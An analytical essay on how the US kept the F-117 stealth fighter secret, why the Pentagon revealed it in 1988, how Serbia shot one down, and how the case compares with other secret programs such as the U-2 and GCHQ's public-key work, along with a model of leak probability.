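The average is an imperfect comparison because the F-117 flew different missions. It attacked some of the most heavily defended targets, which makes its record more impressive. The Spokesman-Review reported that Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, made a similar point in his rebuttal to GAO. But the F-117 flew only at night, when Iraqi gunners could not easily see it, and it sometimes had help from aircraft that jammed Iraqi radars.

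GAO also questioned the evidence that the F-117 had surprised the Iraqis. Air Force officials said that anti-aircraft guns did not fire until the first bombs exploded. But pilots of the A-10, which is not a stealth aircraft, usually reported the same thing, and some F-117 pilots said that guns had opened fire before their bombs fell. GAO asked for data on how often the Iraqis had detected the F-117, but the Pentagon refused to provide it. GAO also put the aircraft's bomb hit rate at between 41 and 60 percent, rather than the claimed 80 percent, though this doesn't measure its stealth.

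The war showed that the F-117 could operate over a defended capital, but it did not rigorously test the aircraft against an enemy that had adapted to stealth. GAO noted that Iraq made little use of countermeasures.

### How Serbia shot one down

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Serbian missile battery shot down an F-117 about 20 miles from Belgrade. The battery used the S-125, a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s.

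American officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the loss came from a combination of predictability and bad luck. NATO had restricted the routes F-117s could take. Television crews filmed aircraft taking off from Aviano, in Italy, and spies near the base reported departures to the Serbs. The Serbs could therefore estimate when an F-117 would arrive and where it would fly.

This mattered because a radar that can detect an F-117 only at short range is useful only if the aircraft passes close to it. The Serbian battery was close to the route, and American intelligence had not located it, so the pilot could not plan around it. When he opened his bomb-bay doors, the aircraft briefly became much easier to see on radar. The battery's crew may have used that moment to fire, although the officials thought they might have guided the missile by sight.

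The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later gave more credit to his crew's methods. He said they first detected the aircraft with an old low-frequency radar, turned on their targeting radar for only seconds at a time, and moved the battery often. His account is plausible, since stealth works least well against low-frequency radars. Brief radar use and frequent moves also helped protect the battery from American missiles that homed in on radar signals, which had ruined Iraq's missile batteries in 1991.

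Jumper called the shootdown "a lucky shot." That is partly fair, since F-117s had flown hundreds of sorties against heavy defenses and this was the only one an enemy had shot down. But the missile crew had also improved its chances, and it did so without any secret about how the F-117 was built. It most needed to know where the aircraft would fly that night.

A defender could also try to overcome stealth with a stronger radar, but this is expensive, because the fourth-root rule applies to the radar's power, P, as well:

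R ∝ (P × σ)^(1/4)

If a designer cuts an aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000, a defender who changes nothing else needs 10,000 times the radar power to detect it at the same range. Better electronics are a more promising answer. According to War on the Rocks, advances in radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft.

### Which secret protected the lead?

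The secret of how to build stealth aircraft extended the American lead the most, and the difficulty of the engineering protected that secret better than classification did. China obtained many American documents and still needed two decades to produce its own stealth fighter.

Knowing that stealth worked helped rivals less than one might expect. The CIA thought that American interest in stealth had probably spurred Soviet research in the early 1980s, but no Russian stealth fighter flew until 29 years after Brown's press conference. Knowing that the F-117 squadron existed would have helped them even less, because a government deciding whether to invest in stealth could already rely on Brown's announcement. Hiding the squadron therefore probably extended the American lead by less than a year.

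Secrets about performance mattered more for countermeasures, and photographs of an aircraft reveal little about its performance. Pictures of the J-20 were already on the web in January 2011, but Cheung (2011) could not tell from them whether the aircraft was a breakthrough or a modest improvement. An Iraqi officer looking at photographs of the F-117 would have had the same difficulty.

Much of the US lead in stealth came from other countries' circumstances and choices, rather than from secrecy or the difficulty of building stealth aircraft. China was poor when the F-117 entered service and had little experience of designing modern fighters. Many other countries preferred to buy fighters rather than develop their own. India, for example, agreed in December 2010 to acquire fighters based on Russia's T-50, although it later withdrew. For more than two decades after the Cold War, the main opponents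 of the United States were what CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, described as regional powers, none of which could have built a stealth aircraft.

The Soviet collapse in 1991 may have been the largest of these causes. In 1987, American intelligence agencies thought a Soviet stealth fighter might appear as early as the mid-1990s. They may have overestimated Soviet industry, but if the Soviet Union had survived and met that date, the American lead over Moscow would have been about 12 years instead of 37.

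## Why did the Pentagon acknowledge the aircraft in November 1988?

On 10 November 1988, two days after George Bush won the presidential election, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Dan Howard, confirmed that the Air Force had a stealth fighter. He gave the dates of its first flight and of its becoming ready for combat, admitted three crashes, and released one photograph. The headline "Surprise, Surprise—It Exists" ran on the front page of the Tonopah newspaper the next day.

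Howard said the Air Force needed to fly the aircraft by day so that the squadron could work with other units. This was probably true, but it had been true since 1983, so it can't by itself explain the date.

### The announcement that the Pentagon canceled

The Pentagon had planned to acknowledge the aircraft five weeks earlier, at a press briefing on 4 October. Senator Chic Hecht of Nevada, a Republican in a tight race for reelection, scheduled his own press conference to coincide with it. Congressional sources told the Los Angeles Times that the Hecht and Bush campaigns had both pushed hard for the briefing.

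The Pentagon notified members of Congress on the Monday. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, protested to Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor as defense secretary. They warned that the disclosure could harm national security and would look like electioneering. In September 1980 Reagan had accused Brown of having "breached one of this nation's most closely held military secrets" to distract voters, and Democrats threatened to quote those words against Bush and Hecht. Some in the Air Force reportedly also objected, because they thought the information would help adversaries.

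The Pentagon canceled the briefing, and Howard would not admit he had planned one. Carlucci said any announcement would wait until after the election, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *High Invisibility*. By then there was not much left to hide. The Associated Press wrote that there was "little doubt that an airplane that officially doesn't exist, does."

Mahnken writes that the Reagan administration delayed the announcement until after the election because it had accused Carter of using stealth for political gain in 1980. The events of October suggest that the administration was less principled than that, and that it tried to announce the aircraft before the election but backed down when Democrats objected.

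The election therefore explains the five-week delay better than it explains the decision to acknowledge the aircraft. If publicity for the two campaigns had been the only motive, the Pentagon would have had little reason to go ahead on 10 November, after Bush had won and Hecht had lost. Officials must have had another reason, unless they felt that the failed briefing had made further silence pointless.

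### Which motives are on record

The best-supported explanation is that the Air Force wanted to fly the F-117 by day. Howard publicly gave this as the main reason, and the Air Force acted on it quickly. Daytime flights had begun by 14 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988).

Contemporary reporting also suggests that the B-2 affected the timing. Unnamed defense officials told the Los Angeles Times on 10 November that the bomber's unveiling, due on the 22nd, had partly prompted the decision. The Pentagon had announced in August that it would show the B-2 in mid-November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Aircraft Scheduled for Mid-November Debut* (1988). The newspaper did not report how the officials connected the two aircraft. One likely reason is that reporters who had just seen a stealth bomber would have asked about the stealth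 fighter, and refusing to comment would have seemed absurd.

Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1993 that so much had become public by November 1988 that the Pentagon could no longer justify the expense of total secrecy. The magazine named no official as its source, but the explanation makes sense because each leak reduced the value of the secret, while the cost of keeping it grew with the size of the unit.

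The size of that cost is uncertain. For the B-2, Mahnken gives an estimate that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost. At the same rate, secrecy would account for roughly $600 million to $860 million of the F-117 program's $6.56 billion. But the announcement didn't save much of this money, because the Air Force had already built the hangars and bought most of the aircraft. It didn't end the weekly airlift either, because the wing stayed at Tonopah. In 1990, the Air Force was planning to move the wing in 1992 to Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which was easier to reach.

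Two other motives are inferences. In a 2021 article, Mahnken described the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 as part of a long effort to make the Soviet Union spend money on defenses, but Howard gave no such reason for the F-117. In the closest contemporary statement, the Air Force said of the B-2 that it was important for the Soviets to realize such a weapon existed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealth bomber rolls out of shadows into spotlight* (1988). Some officials may have thought the same about the F-117.

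The Air Force may also have wanted to impress Congress. It had already received most of its F-117s but still needed funding for the B-2, and GAO estimated that 132 B-2s could cost $68.5 billion. Showing Congress a stealth aircraft that already worked could help the Air Force win that funding. When F-117s bombed Panama a year later, Time's *Bombing Run on Congress* argued that the mission was a publicity campaign aimed at Congress. That article is about 1989, so it is only weak evidence of what officials wanted in 1988.

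The Pentagon probably had several of these motives. By 1988 the fleet was nearly complete and needed to train with the rest of the Air Force, and the press had already exposed most of what the Pentagon was trying to hide. The B-2's upcoming unveiling gave officials a deadline.

### Tired pilots and the two fatal crashes

StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001) attributes the crashes that killed Mulhare in 1986 and Stewart in 1987 to pilot fatigue, but gives no evidence. In 1990 Air & Space Forces Magazine said the primary cause of both was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses his sense of which way the aircraft is pointing or moving. The magazine added that the layout of the cockpit panel had contributed.

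Both explanations could be right, because fatigue makes it harder for a pilot to notice and correct disorientation. Mulhare took off at 1:13 a.m., on the last flight of the night's schedule, according to The X-Hunters.

Secrecy caused only part of the fatigue. Pilots would have flown at night anyway, but at first they waited until an hour after sunset, so in July they started after nine o'clock. Once the aircraft was public, they could start at sunset, and new pilots could fly by day. Colonel Tolin said flying by day was "a lot easier, especially on your first ride," which pilots had to fly without an instructor aboard.

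StrategyPage also attributes a fatal F-117 crash in 1995 to fatigue, when the aircraft had been public for more than six years. The demands of flying alone at night may therefore have mattered more than the secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted only three accidents in nine years of flying, one of the best safety records in the Air Force. Secrecy may have contributed to the two deaths, but there is too little evidence to say that it caused them.

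### A weapon that other commanders could not plan for

A secret weapon is also hard to include in a war plan. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes classified war games in which many players lack the clearances to learn about secret weapons. The organizers ask these players to trust that the weapons exist and will work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust." Commanders who know a weapon only from such games are poorly prepared to use it. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) adds that a weapon is likely to disappoint if its users cannot practice with it in realistic conditions.

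The F-117's pilots practiced constantly, but mostly by themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 1990 that the wing had recently taken part in two Red Flag exercises, which simulate air combat, and one Blue Flag, in which staffs practice running an air war. The exercises were meant to fit the F-117 into war plans, nearly seven years after it was ready for war. In a speech that month, printed as *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"* (2009), Ben Rich said the wing was "just beginning to be fully utilized" within Tactical Air Command. If war had broken out in Europe in 1985, most of the officers planning the air campaign would probably have been learning about the F-117 for the first time.

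The aircraft's first combat mission, over Panama in December 1989, showed how easily coordination could fail, but it came a year after the announcement, and secrecy is not needed to explain the failure. Commanders changed the plan at the last minute, and the first pilot dropped his bomb where the second was supposed to drop his. The second pilot thought the original plan was back in force and missed by 325 yards. Reports of "direct hits" still reached Washington, apparently because nobody had assessed the damage.

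### Libya, April 1986

In April 1986 a bomb exploded in a West Berlin discotheque that American soldiers often visited. The United States blamed Libya and bombed it ten days later.

The story that Weinberger kept the F-117 out of this raid seems to come from Rich's memoirs, Mahnken's only source for it. Rich did not choose the aircraft for the raid, so he presumably heard the story from someone else. He may have liked the idea that the Air Force had nearly chosen his aircraft. The story is plausible, but it needs support from a government record or someone who took part in the decision.

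Weinberger would have had good reason to hesitate. Libya had bought its air defenses largely from the Soviet Union, and if an F-117 had crashed there, Soviet engineers might have examined the wreckage. The Air Force sent F-111s from Britain instead and lost one with its two crew members. Nobody can know whether F-117s would have done better. If Rich's account is right, Weinberger kept the aircraft out of a real attack so that it could still surprise the Soviet Union in a possible war.

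### What stayed secret after the announcement

On 10 November Howard and the Air Force refused to discuss the F-117's cost, dimensions, speed, combat role, materials or major subcontractors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), aviation experts thought the Pentagon had chosen the photograph to conceal the aircraft's real dimensions.

Five months later, Aviation Week revealed the aircraft's shape in a grainy telephoto picture of an F-117 flying near Edwards Air Force Base in California. The picture showed the full silhouette, including the sweep of the wings and the W-shaped trailing edge, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. A photographer could hardly have taken it at night, so the Air Force gave up one of its remaining secrets to train in daylight.

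By mid-1990 the Air Force had published the F-117's dimensions and cost, but it would not say how the aircraft defended itself or whether its pilots used night-vision goggles. Even the tanker crews who refueled F-117s on the first part of their flight to the Persian Gulf that year did not have the aircraft's refueling data.

### When should a government reveal a hidden weapon?

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) treats the choice between hiding and revealing a clandestine military capability as a trade-off. Such capabilities lose much of their value once a rival knows enough to counter them, because they usually exploit a weakness that the rival could repair. Hiding one preserves its effect in war, but it cannot deter a rival who does not know it exists.

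In their 2017 article, Green and Long illustrated this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine to deter an attack but doesn't tell anyone in time. A real government can't solve the problem just by announcing its clandestine capability, because a rival may not believe the claim, and a convincing demonstration may show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

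They argue that a government is more likely to reveal a capability if it "can potentially be duplicated" and if the rival may be unable to counter it. "Duplicated" most likely means that the owner has, or could obtain, a substitute, not that the rival can copy the weapon. The 2017 article also contrasts "unique, irreplaceable" capabilities with ordinary ones. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about the article, Austin Long asked how unique the capability is among the owner's own weapons. A government can more easily give up one capability if it has other ways to do the same job.

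The two conditions give four combinations:

| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner has no substitute** | Hide it. Example: Canopy Wing, an alleged American program to disrupt Soviet military command | Depends on the case |
| **Owner has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal it. Example: American recordings of Soviet air-defense radio, released in 1983 after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner |

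Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept its success secret because it had few other ways to get early warning of a major war and thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness that made their submarines detectable. The Walker spy ring later gave the secret away. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability and spoke about it openly, because officials believed that Soviet industry could not build truly quiet submarines. Long thinks this openness helped shape the competition. But the Soviet Union was buying the Toshiba machines for quieter propellers in those same years, so American officials may have been too confident.

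Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime. In a major war, the owner simply uses it. If the owner reveals it in a crisis, the rival may back down, fix the weakness, and return two years later.

Neither condition accounts for imitation. A rival who learns about a weapon may build one as well as find a way to counter it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes Green and Long, discusses this risk that technology will spread. The risk matters most for a capability that is easy to build once someone knows it is possible. It was a weak reason to keep the F-117 secret in 1988, since Brown had already confirmed that stealth worked and the engineering took rivals decades.

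### How well does this explain the F-117?

The F-117 was the only stealth aircraft the United States had in service in 1983, which was a reason to hide it. But the United States also had reason to think the Soviet Union would be slow to respond. According to Mahnken, a secret 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. Soviet sensors and data processing were too limited, and Soviet engineers lacked sophisticated ranges for measuring faint radar echoes. The United States also had a spy, Adolf Tolkachev, inside a Soviet radar design bureau until 1985.

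The F-117 therefore belonged in the top right of the table, where the answer depends on the case. By November 1988 the B-2, a partial substitute, was eight months from its first flight, which made disclosure somewhat easier to justify. The theory fits what the Pentagon did, but it would have fit an announcement in 1985 almost as well.

The theory also fits the F-117's performance better than its existence. Knowing that the aircraft existed did not help Iraq shoot one down in 1991, and the Pentagon kept secret the technical details that might have helped more. Holmes recommends this approach in general, arguing that a government can reveal what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data.

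The United States also didn't need to reveal the F-117 to get some deterrence from stealth. In January 1987, while still keeping the squadron secret, Weinberger wrote that the technology promised to make much of the Soviet air-defense system obsolete. Green and Long believe that the United States let the Soviets know that stealth worked but fed them false details about how it worked. They think it may have targeted these details using the Farewell Dossier, documents obtained by French intelligence that showed what Western technology the KGB wanted. They point out that in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This doesn't show that the deception worked, because Soviet weapons took so long to develop that there might have been no such system anyway.

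The theory's largest gap is that it is about messages to a rival, while the reasons on record in 1988 were mostly domestic. The Air Force wanted to train by day, two campaigns wanted publicity, and the Pentagon was about to display an expensive bomber.

### Mahnken's milestones

Mahnken's model makes more room for such practical concerns. It describes a weapons program by five dates, and a "classified program" is one that the government unveils some time after starting it. The F-117's dates would be:

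| Milestone | What it means | F-117 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The government authorizes the program | November 1978 |
| Deployment | The weapon reaches initial operational capability | October 1983 |
| Unveiling | The government publicly acknowledges it | November 1988 |
| Employment | The weapon is first used in combat | December 1989 |
| Compromise | An adversary learns about its capabilities in detail | Unknown; perhaps after Serbia recovered wreckage in March 1999 |

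The model clearly shows the F-117's unusual feature, the five years between deployment and unveiling. But the unveiling was more gradual than a single date suggests. Brown confirmed the technology in 1980, the press reported the squadron in 1986, and the public did not see the aircraft up close until 1990.

The date of first combat is also less informative than Mahnken's model suggests, because combat does not always test a weapon. The F-117 had no radar network to evade in Panama, according to the wing's own history, released by the U.S. Department of Defense, although military sources told the Los Angeles Times for *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter* that it had slipped past air defenses there. The aircraft's first real test came 13 months later, over Iraq.

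Mahnken also lists five considerations for deciding whether to reveal a weapon: how much it matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival can counter it, how much that will cost, and how soon the owner can take the next step. Most of these favored disclosing the F-117 well before 1988, so the secrecy Perry originally chose continued after much of the case for it had gone. The Soviet Union cared intensely about air defense and would have needed years and a lot of money to adapt, and the United States was already building the B-2.

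Finally, the model assumes that secrecy delays a rival's response. Mahnken himself reports that after the F-117 was deployed, the Soviet military increased its air-defense budget by 8 percent a year. If this was a response to stealth and began before November 1988, the Soviet Union was responding before Howard's announcement. But the money may have gone to programs it would have pursued anyway. The Soviet Union dissolved three years after the announcement, too soon for anyone to see how much difference revealing the aircraft would have made.

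## Which conditions kept it covert, and do they hold in other cases?

The Air Force kept the F-117 officially secret through five years of service, despite two fatal crashes and extensive press coverage. Seven conditions seem to explain most of this. The Air Force worked hard to create some of them, and others came from the nature of stealth aircraft or from luck.

### Seven conditions

1. Practice leaves little trace. Crews can train with the capability and maintain it without producing much that an outsider could see or record. F-117 pilots managed this by flying in the dark.
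2. People and equipment sit at a few controlled sites. Lockheed built the F-117 in Burbank, and nearly everything else happened on closed ranges in Nevada.
3. A true but incomplete cover activity exists. It accounts for what outsiders can see, and it survives checking because it is really happening. The F-117 unit had its A-7s.
4. One customer pays and needs no publicity. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, points out that stealth had no commercial uses, so Lockheed had no other buyers to impress. Mahnken notes that managers of weapons programs usually want to show off results to protect their funding. The F-117's managers could do this in private, for a few members of Congress.
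5. Secrecy is legally enforceable. People who talk can lose their clearances, their jobs or their freedom. After enough years they may need no threats. One retired aerospace engineer, whom Westwick quotes, had spent "forty years trying to be a gray face."
6. Few rivals are close to the same result. A rival who gets there independently can publish it, and no fence or contract prevents that. With stealth aircraft, the nearest rivals were decades behind.
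7. The owner does not use the capability where victims or wreckage would expose it. In late 1969 an American D-21 spy drone came down on Soviet territory, and Moscow was reportedly able to study it, according to Mahnken. The F-117 saw no combat until after the Pentagon had acknowledged it.

This list comes from one success, so some of the conditions may have mattered little. The F-117 stayed officially secret even after two of them failed. One of the aircraft crashed outside the closed range in 1986, and by 1987 the A-7s had begun to give the unit away. Other secrets can help show which conditions matter most.

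### The U-2

The U-2 was a spy plane that Lockheed built for the CIA in the 1950s. It photographed the Soviet Union from about 66,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could reach.

The CIA hid the U-2 carefully on the ground. In April 1955 Richard Bissell, who ran the project, flew over Nevada with Lockheed's Kelly Johnson to look for a test site, and they found an airstrip beside the salt flat at Groom Lake. Bissell asked the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the land, which put the base inside a nuclear test site, according to Richelson. The base was ready by July. The government announced the U-2 as a weather research aircraft, and some U-2s did carry weather instruments. The public therefore knew that the aircraft existed but not what it was for.

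None of this helped once the aircraft was over the Soviet Union. In the ten days from 4 July 1956, U-2s based at Wiesbaden, in West Germany, flew deep into Soviet airspace five times. Soviet radar tracked them, according to the CIA's *The U-2 Program*. This greatly disturbed President Eisenhower, whose advisers had told him that the Soviets would detect very few of the flights.

The Soviet protest note listed dates, times and cities, but misidentified the single-engine U-2 as a twin-engine jet bomber. The Cold War Museum suggests that Soviet pilots had not got close enough to identify it. Eisenhower ordered the flights to stop, though they later resumed. The CIA tried to shrink the aircraft's radar echo, with little success. On 1 March 1958 Soviet radar tracked a U-2 with anti-radar modifications flying from Atsugi, Japan. The Soviet ambassador protested four days later, according to a declassified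 paper on The Black Vault, a website that collects such documents.

The Soviet Union knew about the U-2 flights within days, but the American public did not learn the truth for almost four more years. When Moscow protested in 1956, Washington denied that American military aircraft had made the flights, which was literally true because the U-2s belonged to the CIA. Moscow also had reason to say little, since a full account would have shown that its air defenses could not stop the flights.

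On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane deep inside Soviet territory. American officials assumed the pilot was dead and said a weather plane had strayed off course. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then revealed that the Soviets had the wreckage and had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. The Pentagon's "no comment" on the F-117 could not have failed so badly, because it made no claim that could be disproved.

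Some of the program's other secrets lasted much longer. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) is the CIA's official history of the U-2. The agency did not release the version that drew wide attention to Groom Lake until 2013, 53 years after Powers was shot down.

### Tacit Blue

Tacit Blue was a stealthy test aircraft that Northrop built to see whether a plane could watch a battlefield from near the front without enemy radar detecting it. It made 135 flights between 1982 and 1985, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1996. Westwick says Northrop built one, while Mahnken says two. Both could be right if the second was a spare that never flew.

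Tacit Blue stayed secret for about 14 years after its first flight, nearly three times as long as the F-117's years in secret service, but it was much easier to hide. It flew less than once a week, from a test range already closed to the public, and it needed no squadron of pilots and no weekly airlift for thousands of people. For the last 11 of those years it sat in storage, where the Air Force only had to restrict access and not disclose it.

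Tacit Blue met all the conditions that applied to it, but it is weak evidence about capabilities in regular use. It mainly shows that a government can keep a small program secret long after it ends.

### The helicopter in Abbottabad

On 2 May 2011, Navy SEALs flew to Abbottabad, Pakistan, to kill Osama bin Laden. They used helicopters with stealth features that the U.S. government had never acknowledged, and one crashed at bin Laden's compound. The SEALs blew up most of it, but the tail survived, and photographs of it soon appeared around the world. Two days after the raid, ABC News reported that experts thought the helicopter came from a secret stealth program. Mahnken cites the crash as an example of how an adversary can learn about a weapon in detail.

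Officials have said very little about the program, so nobody outside the government knows how long the secret had lasted, how crews practiced with the helicopter, or what cover they had. The helicopter may have been in use for many years or been nearly new. It seems to have been a modified Black Hawk, so from a distance it may have passed for an ordinary one.

Using the helicopter may still have been the right decision, despite the loss. The United States had been looking for bin Laden for almost a decade, and a capability is worth little if its owner never uses it. If Rich's story about Libya is true, Weinberger faced the same choice in 1986 and kept the F-117 secret instead of using it.

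The photographs showed the shape of the tail, but not the helicopter's radar echo or how many others like it existed. Pakistan kept the wreckage for some weeks before returning it, so a foreign engineer with access to it could have learned more, particularly about the materials.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Two secrets from the 1970s show how the conditions apply to mathematical ideas, which, unlike aircraft, need no hangar or runway and cannot be exposed by a crash.

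The first, public-key cryptography, belonged to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Anyone can encode a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient holds the private key that decodes it.

James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Malcolm Williamson, another colleague, found a different method the next year, and GCHQ kept all three results secret.

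GCHQ met every condition except the one about rivals. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, only about four years after GCHQ, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found what was essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not admit its work until December 1997, by which time the only secret left was who had been first. It also seems never to have put the methods into service, partly because the computers of the time were too slow, so it kept a discovery secret rather than a capability in regular use.

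The other secret involved IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. It scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using fixed substitution tables. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Some differences in the output appear more often than they would by chance, which reveals parts of the key.

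IBM chose its tables to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, it did not explain the choice, because explaining it would have revealed the attack. The tables themselves were public, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. About 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about it all along.

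IBM had an interest in showing that it had not weakened its own cipher, but Biham and Shamir's results support Coppersmith's account. Tables chosen without knowledge of the attack would probably have been much weaker.

This secret lasted about 16 years even though its main clue was in a public document. Outsiders did not know what to look for and drew the wrong conclusion, much as the press did about the shape of the "F-19." The published cipher was also a true but incomplete cover, since people did use it to protect their data.

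The NSA may have been using the technique against other countries' ciphers during those years, but whether it did is not public. If so, this is the case most like the F-117, because a secret capability was in regular use. It would also have been easier to hide than the F-117, because people whose codes have been broken usually do not find out.

### Comparing the cases

| | F-117 | U-2 | Tacit Blue | 2011 helicopter | GCHQ | IBM and the NSA |
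|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice leaves little trace | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Mostly, though the tables were public |
| Few controlled sites | Yes | Partly; it also flew from bases abroad | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Mostly |
| True but incomplete cover | Yes, but weaker by 1987 | Yes, weather research | Little needed | Unknown | Little needed | Yes, the published cipher |
| One customer, no publicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; IBM also sold to businesses |
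| Legally enforceable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear; IBM agreed to it |
| Few rivals close | Yes | Yes for copying it, no for shooting it down | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes, until about 1990 |
| Not used where use would expose it | Yes, apart from the 1986 crash | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| How long it lasted | 5 years in service | Days from the Soviets, almost 4 years from the public | 14 years from first flight | Unknown | About 4 years before others found it | About 16 years |

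The U-2 and the helicopter each lost its secrecy on a mission over foreign territory. GCHQ's discovery lost its value because other people made it too. How carefully a capability was used and how far behind rivals were distinguish the long-lived secrets from the short-lived ones better than the other conditions do.

Nearly every case had controlled sites and enforceable secrecy, so the comparison cannot show how much these conditions matter. They may well be necessary. A government that could not punish leaks would probably never have started most of these programs, so the table would not include them.

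The IBM case suggests that secrecy does not require a single customer. IBM could sell its cipher to banks without telling them why it was strong, so commercial publicity threatens a secret only if the seller has to reveal it to make the sale.

### How likely was a leak?

All these programs also depended on people keeping quiet. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but his model applies to any secret that many people share.

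Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a small probability p of exposing it in any given year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes assumes that they act independently and that one leak is enough to end the secret. He writes the yearly rate of exposure as

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the probability that the secret has come out within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

For the F-117, take 2,500 people, roughly the number of military personnel in the unit by the end of the 1980s, and five years. Grimes's lowest estimate of p is 4.09 in a million. Then

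φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^2,500 ≈ 0.01017

L = 1 − e^(−0.01017 × 5) ≈ 0.0496

or about a 5 percent chance of exposure. (By coincidence, Grimes puts the largest group that can stay below 5 percent for five years at about 2,520 people.)

Grimes's original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. It made the probability of exposure rise and then fall as conspirators died, as if a secret could come out and then become secret again. In Grimes's *Correction* (2016), he replaced φt with the sum of the yearly rates over the whole period:

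L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

For a group of constant size, this gives the same answer, so the 5 percent figure does not change. Grimes used the constant-size formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

The answer depends heavily on the numbers that go into it:

| Assumption | Chance of exposure in five years |
|---|---|
| 2,500 people, Grimes's lowest p | 5% |
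| The unit grows steadily from 500 people to 2,500, same p | 3% |
| 9,500 people, counting Lockheed's 7,000 secretive workers in Burbank, same p | 17% |
| 2,500 people, Grimes's highest p (245 in a million) | 90% |

The lowest p comes from PRISM, the NSA surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it, though he admitted that far fewer probably did. He chose the high figure because a larger group makes each member look less likely to leak. If only 1,000 people knew, p would be 30 times higher and the F-117's chance of exposure would be about 73 percent.

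The model therefore cannot show whether the F-117's secrecy was lucky or to be expected. It does show that halving the number of people who know a secret roughly halves the chance of a leak, as long as that chance is small. The F-117 unit reduced that number by recruiting people before telling them about the aircraft.

Readers of the journal were harsher. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol complained that Grimes had missed a famous 1972 paper on probabilities that change over time. Another objection on the page was that Grimes's input values were "completely unsupportable." The formula also, oddly, never lets φ exceed 1, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year under the model. This hardly affects the 5 percent figure, but it matters for very large groups.

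### Why the leaks of 1986 do not fit the model

In the summer of 1986, unnamed defense sources told the Washington Post that the F-117s were ready for combat. The Pentagon did not admit that the aircraft existed for more than two years after that, and the press remained unsure whether they were in service. Grimes's model has no room for this partial secrecy. It treats a secret as either kept or exposed, and would count the F-117's as exposed by the summer of 1986 at the latest.

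In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that a leak does not reliably turn an allegation into an accepted fact, because people hear both true and false stories and have to decide whether to believe the source. He also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many secrets need to last only long enough to serve their purpose. The F-117 was still useful if Soviet air-defense officers had read about it but could not track it.

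The leaks about stealth also contradicted each other. According to Westwick, published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square meters. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so the highest estimate implies a range about 47 times that of the lowest. A Soviet analyst could have read every article and still not known whether a given radar would detect the bomber at 200 kilometers or only at 4. Westwick writes that the CIA "did not entirely mind" such leaks.

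Grimes also leaves out exposure by anything other than the people who know the secret. The most damaging event of 1986 was a crash, and the risk of a crash depends on how much pilots fly, not on how many people can keep quiet. The F-117 had one crash outside the closed ranges in five years. If that was its normal rate, the chance of at least one in any five years was

1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

This estimate rests on a single event, so the true figure could be far from it. But it is more than ten times the 5 percent chance of a leak, so accidents were probably a bigger danger to the aircraft's secrecy than disloyal or careless people.

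The crash also made people more likely to talk, as a congressional investigator and Pentagon sources soon did. In Grimes's model, each person is an independent risk, but once reporters know what to ask, many people may let something slip in the same few weeks.

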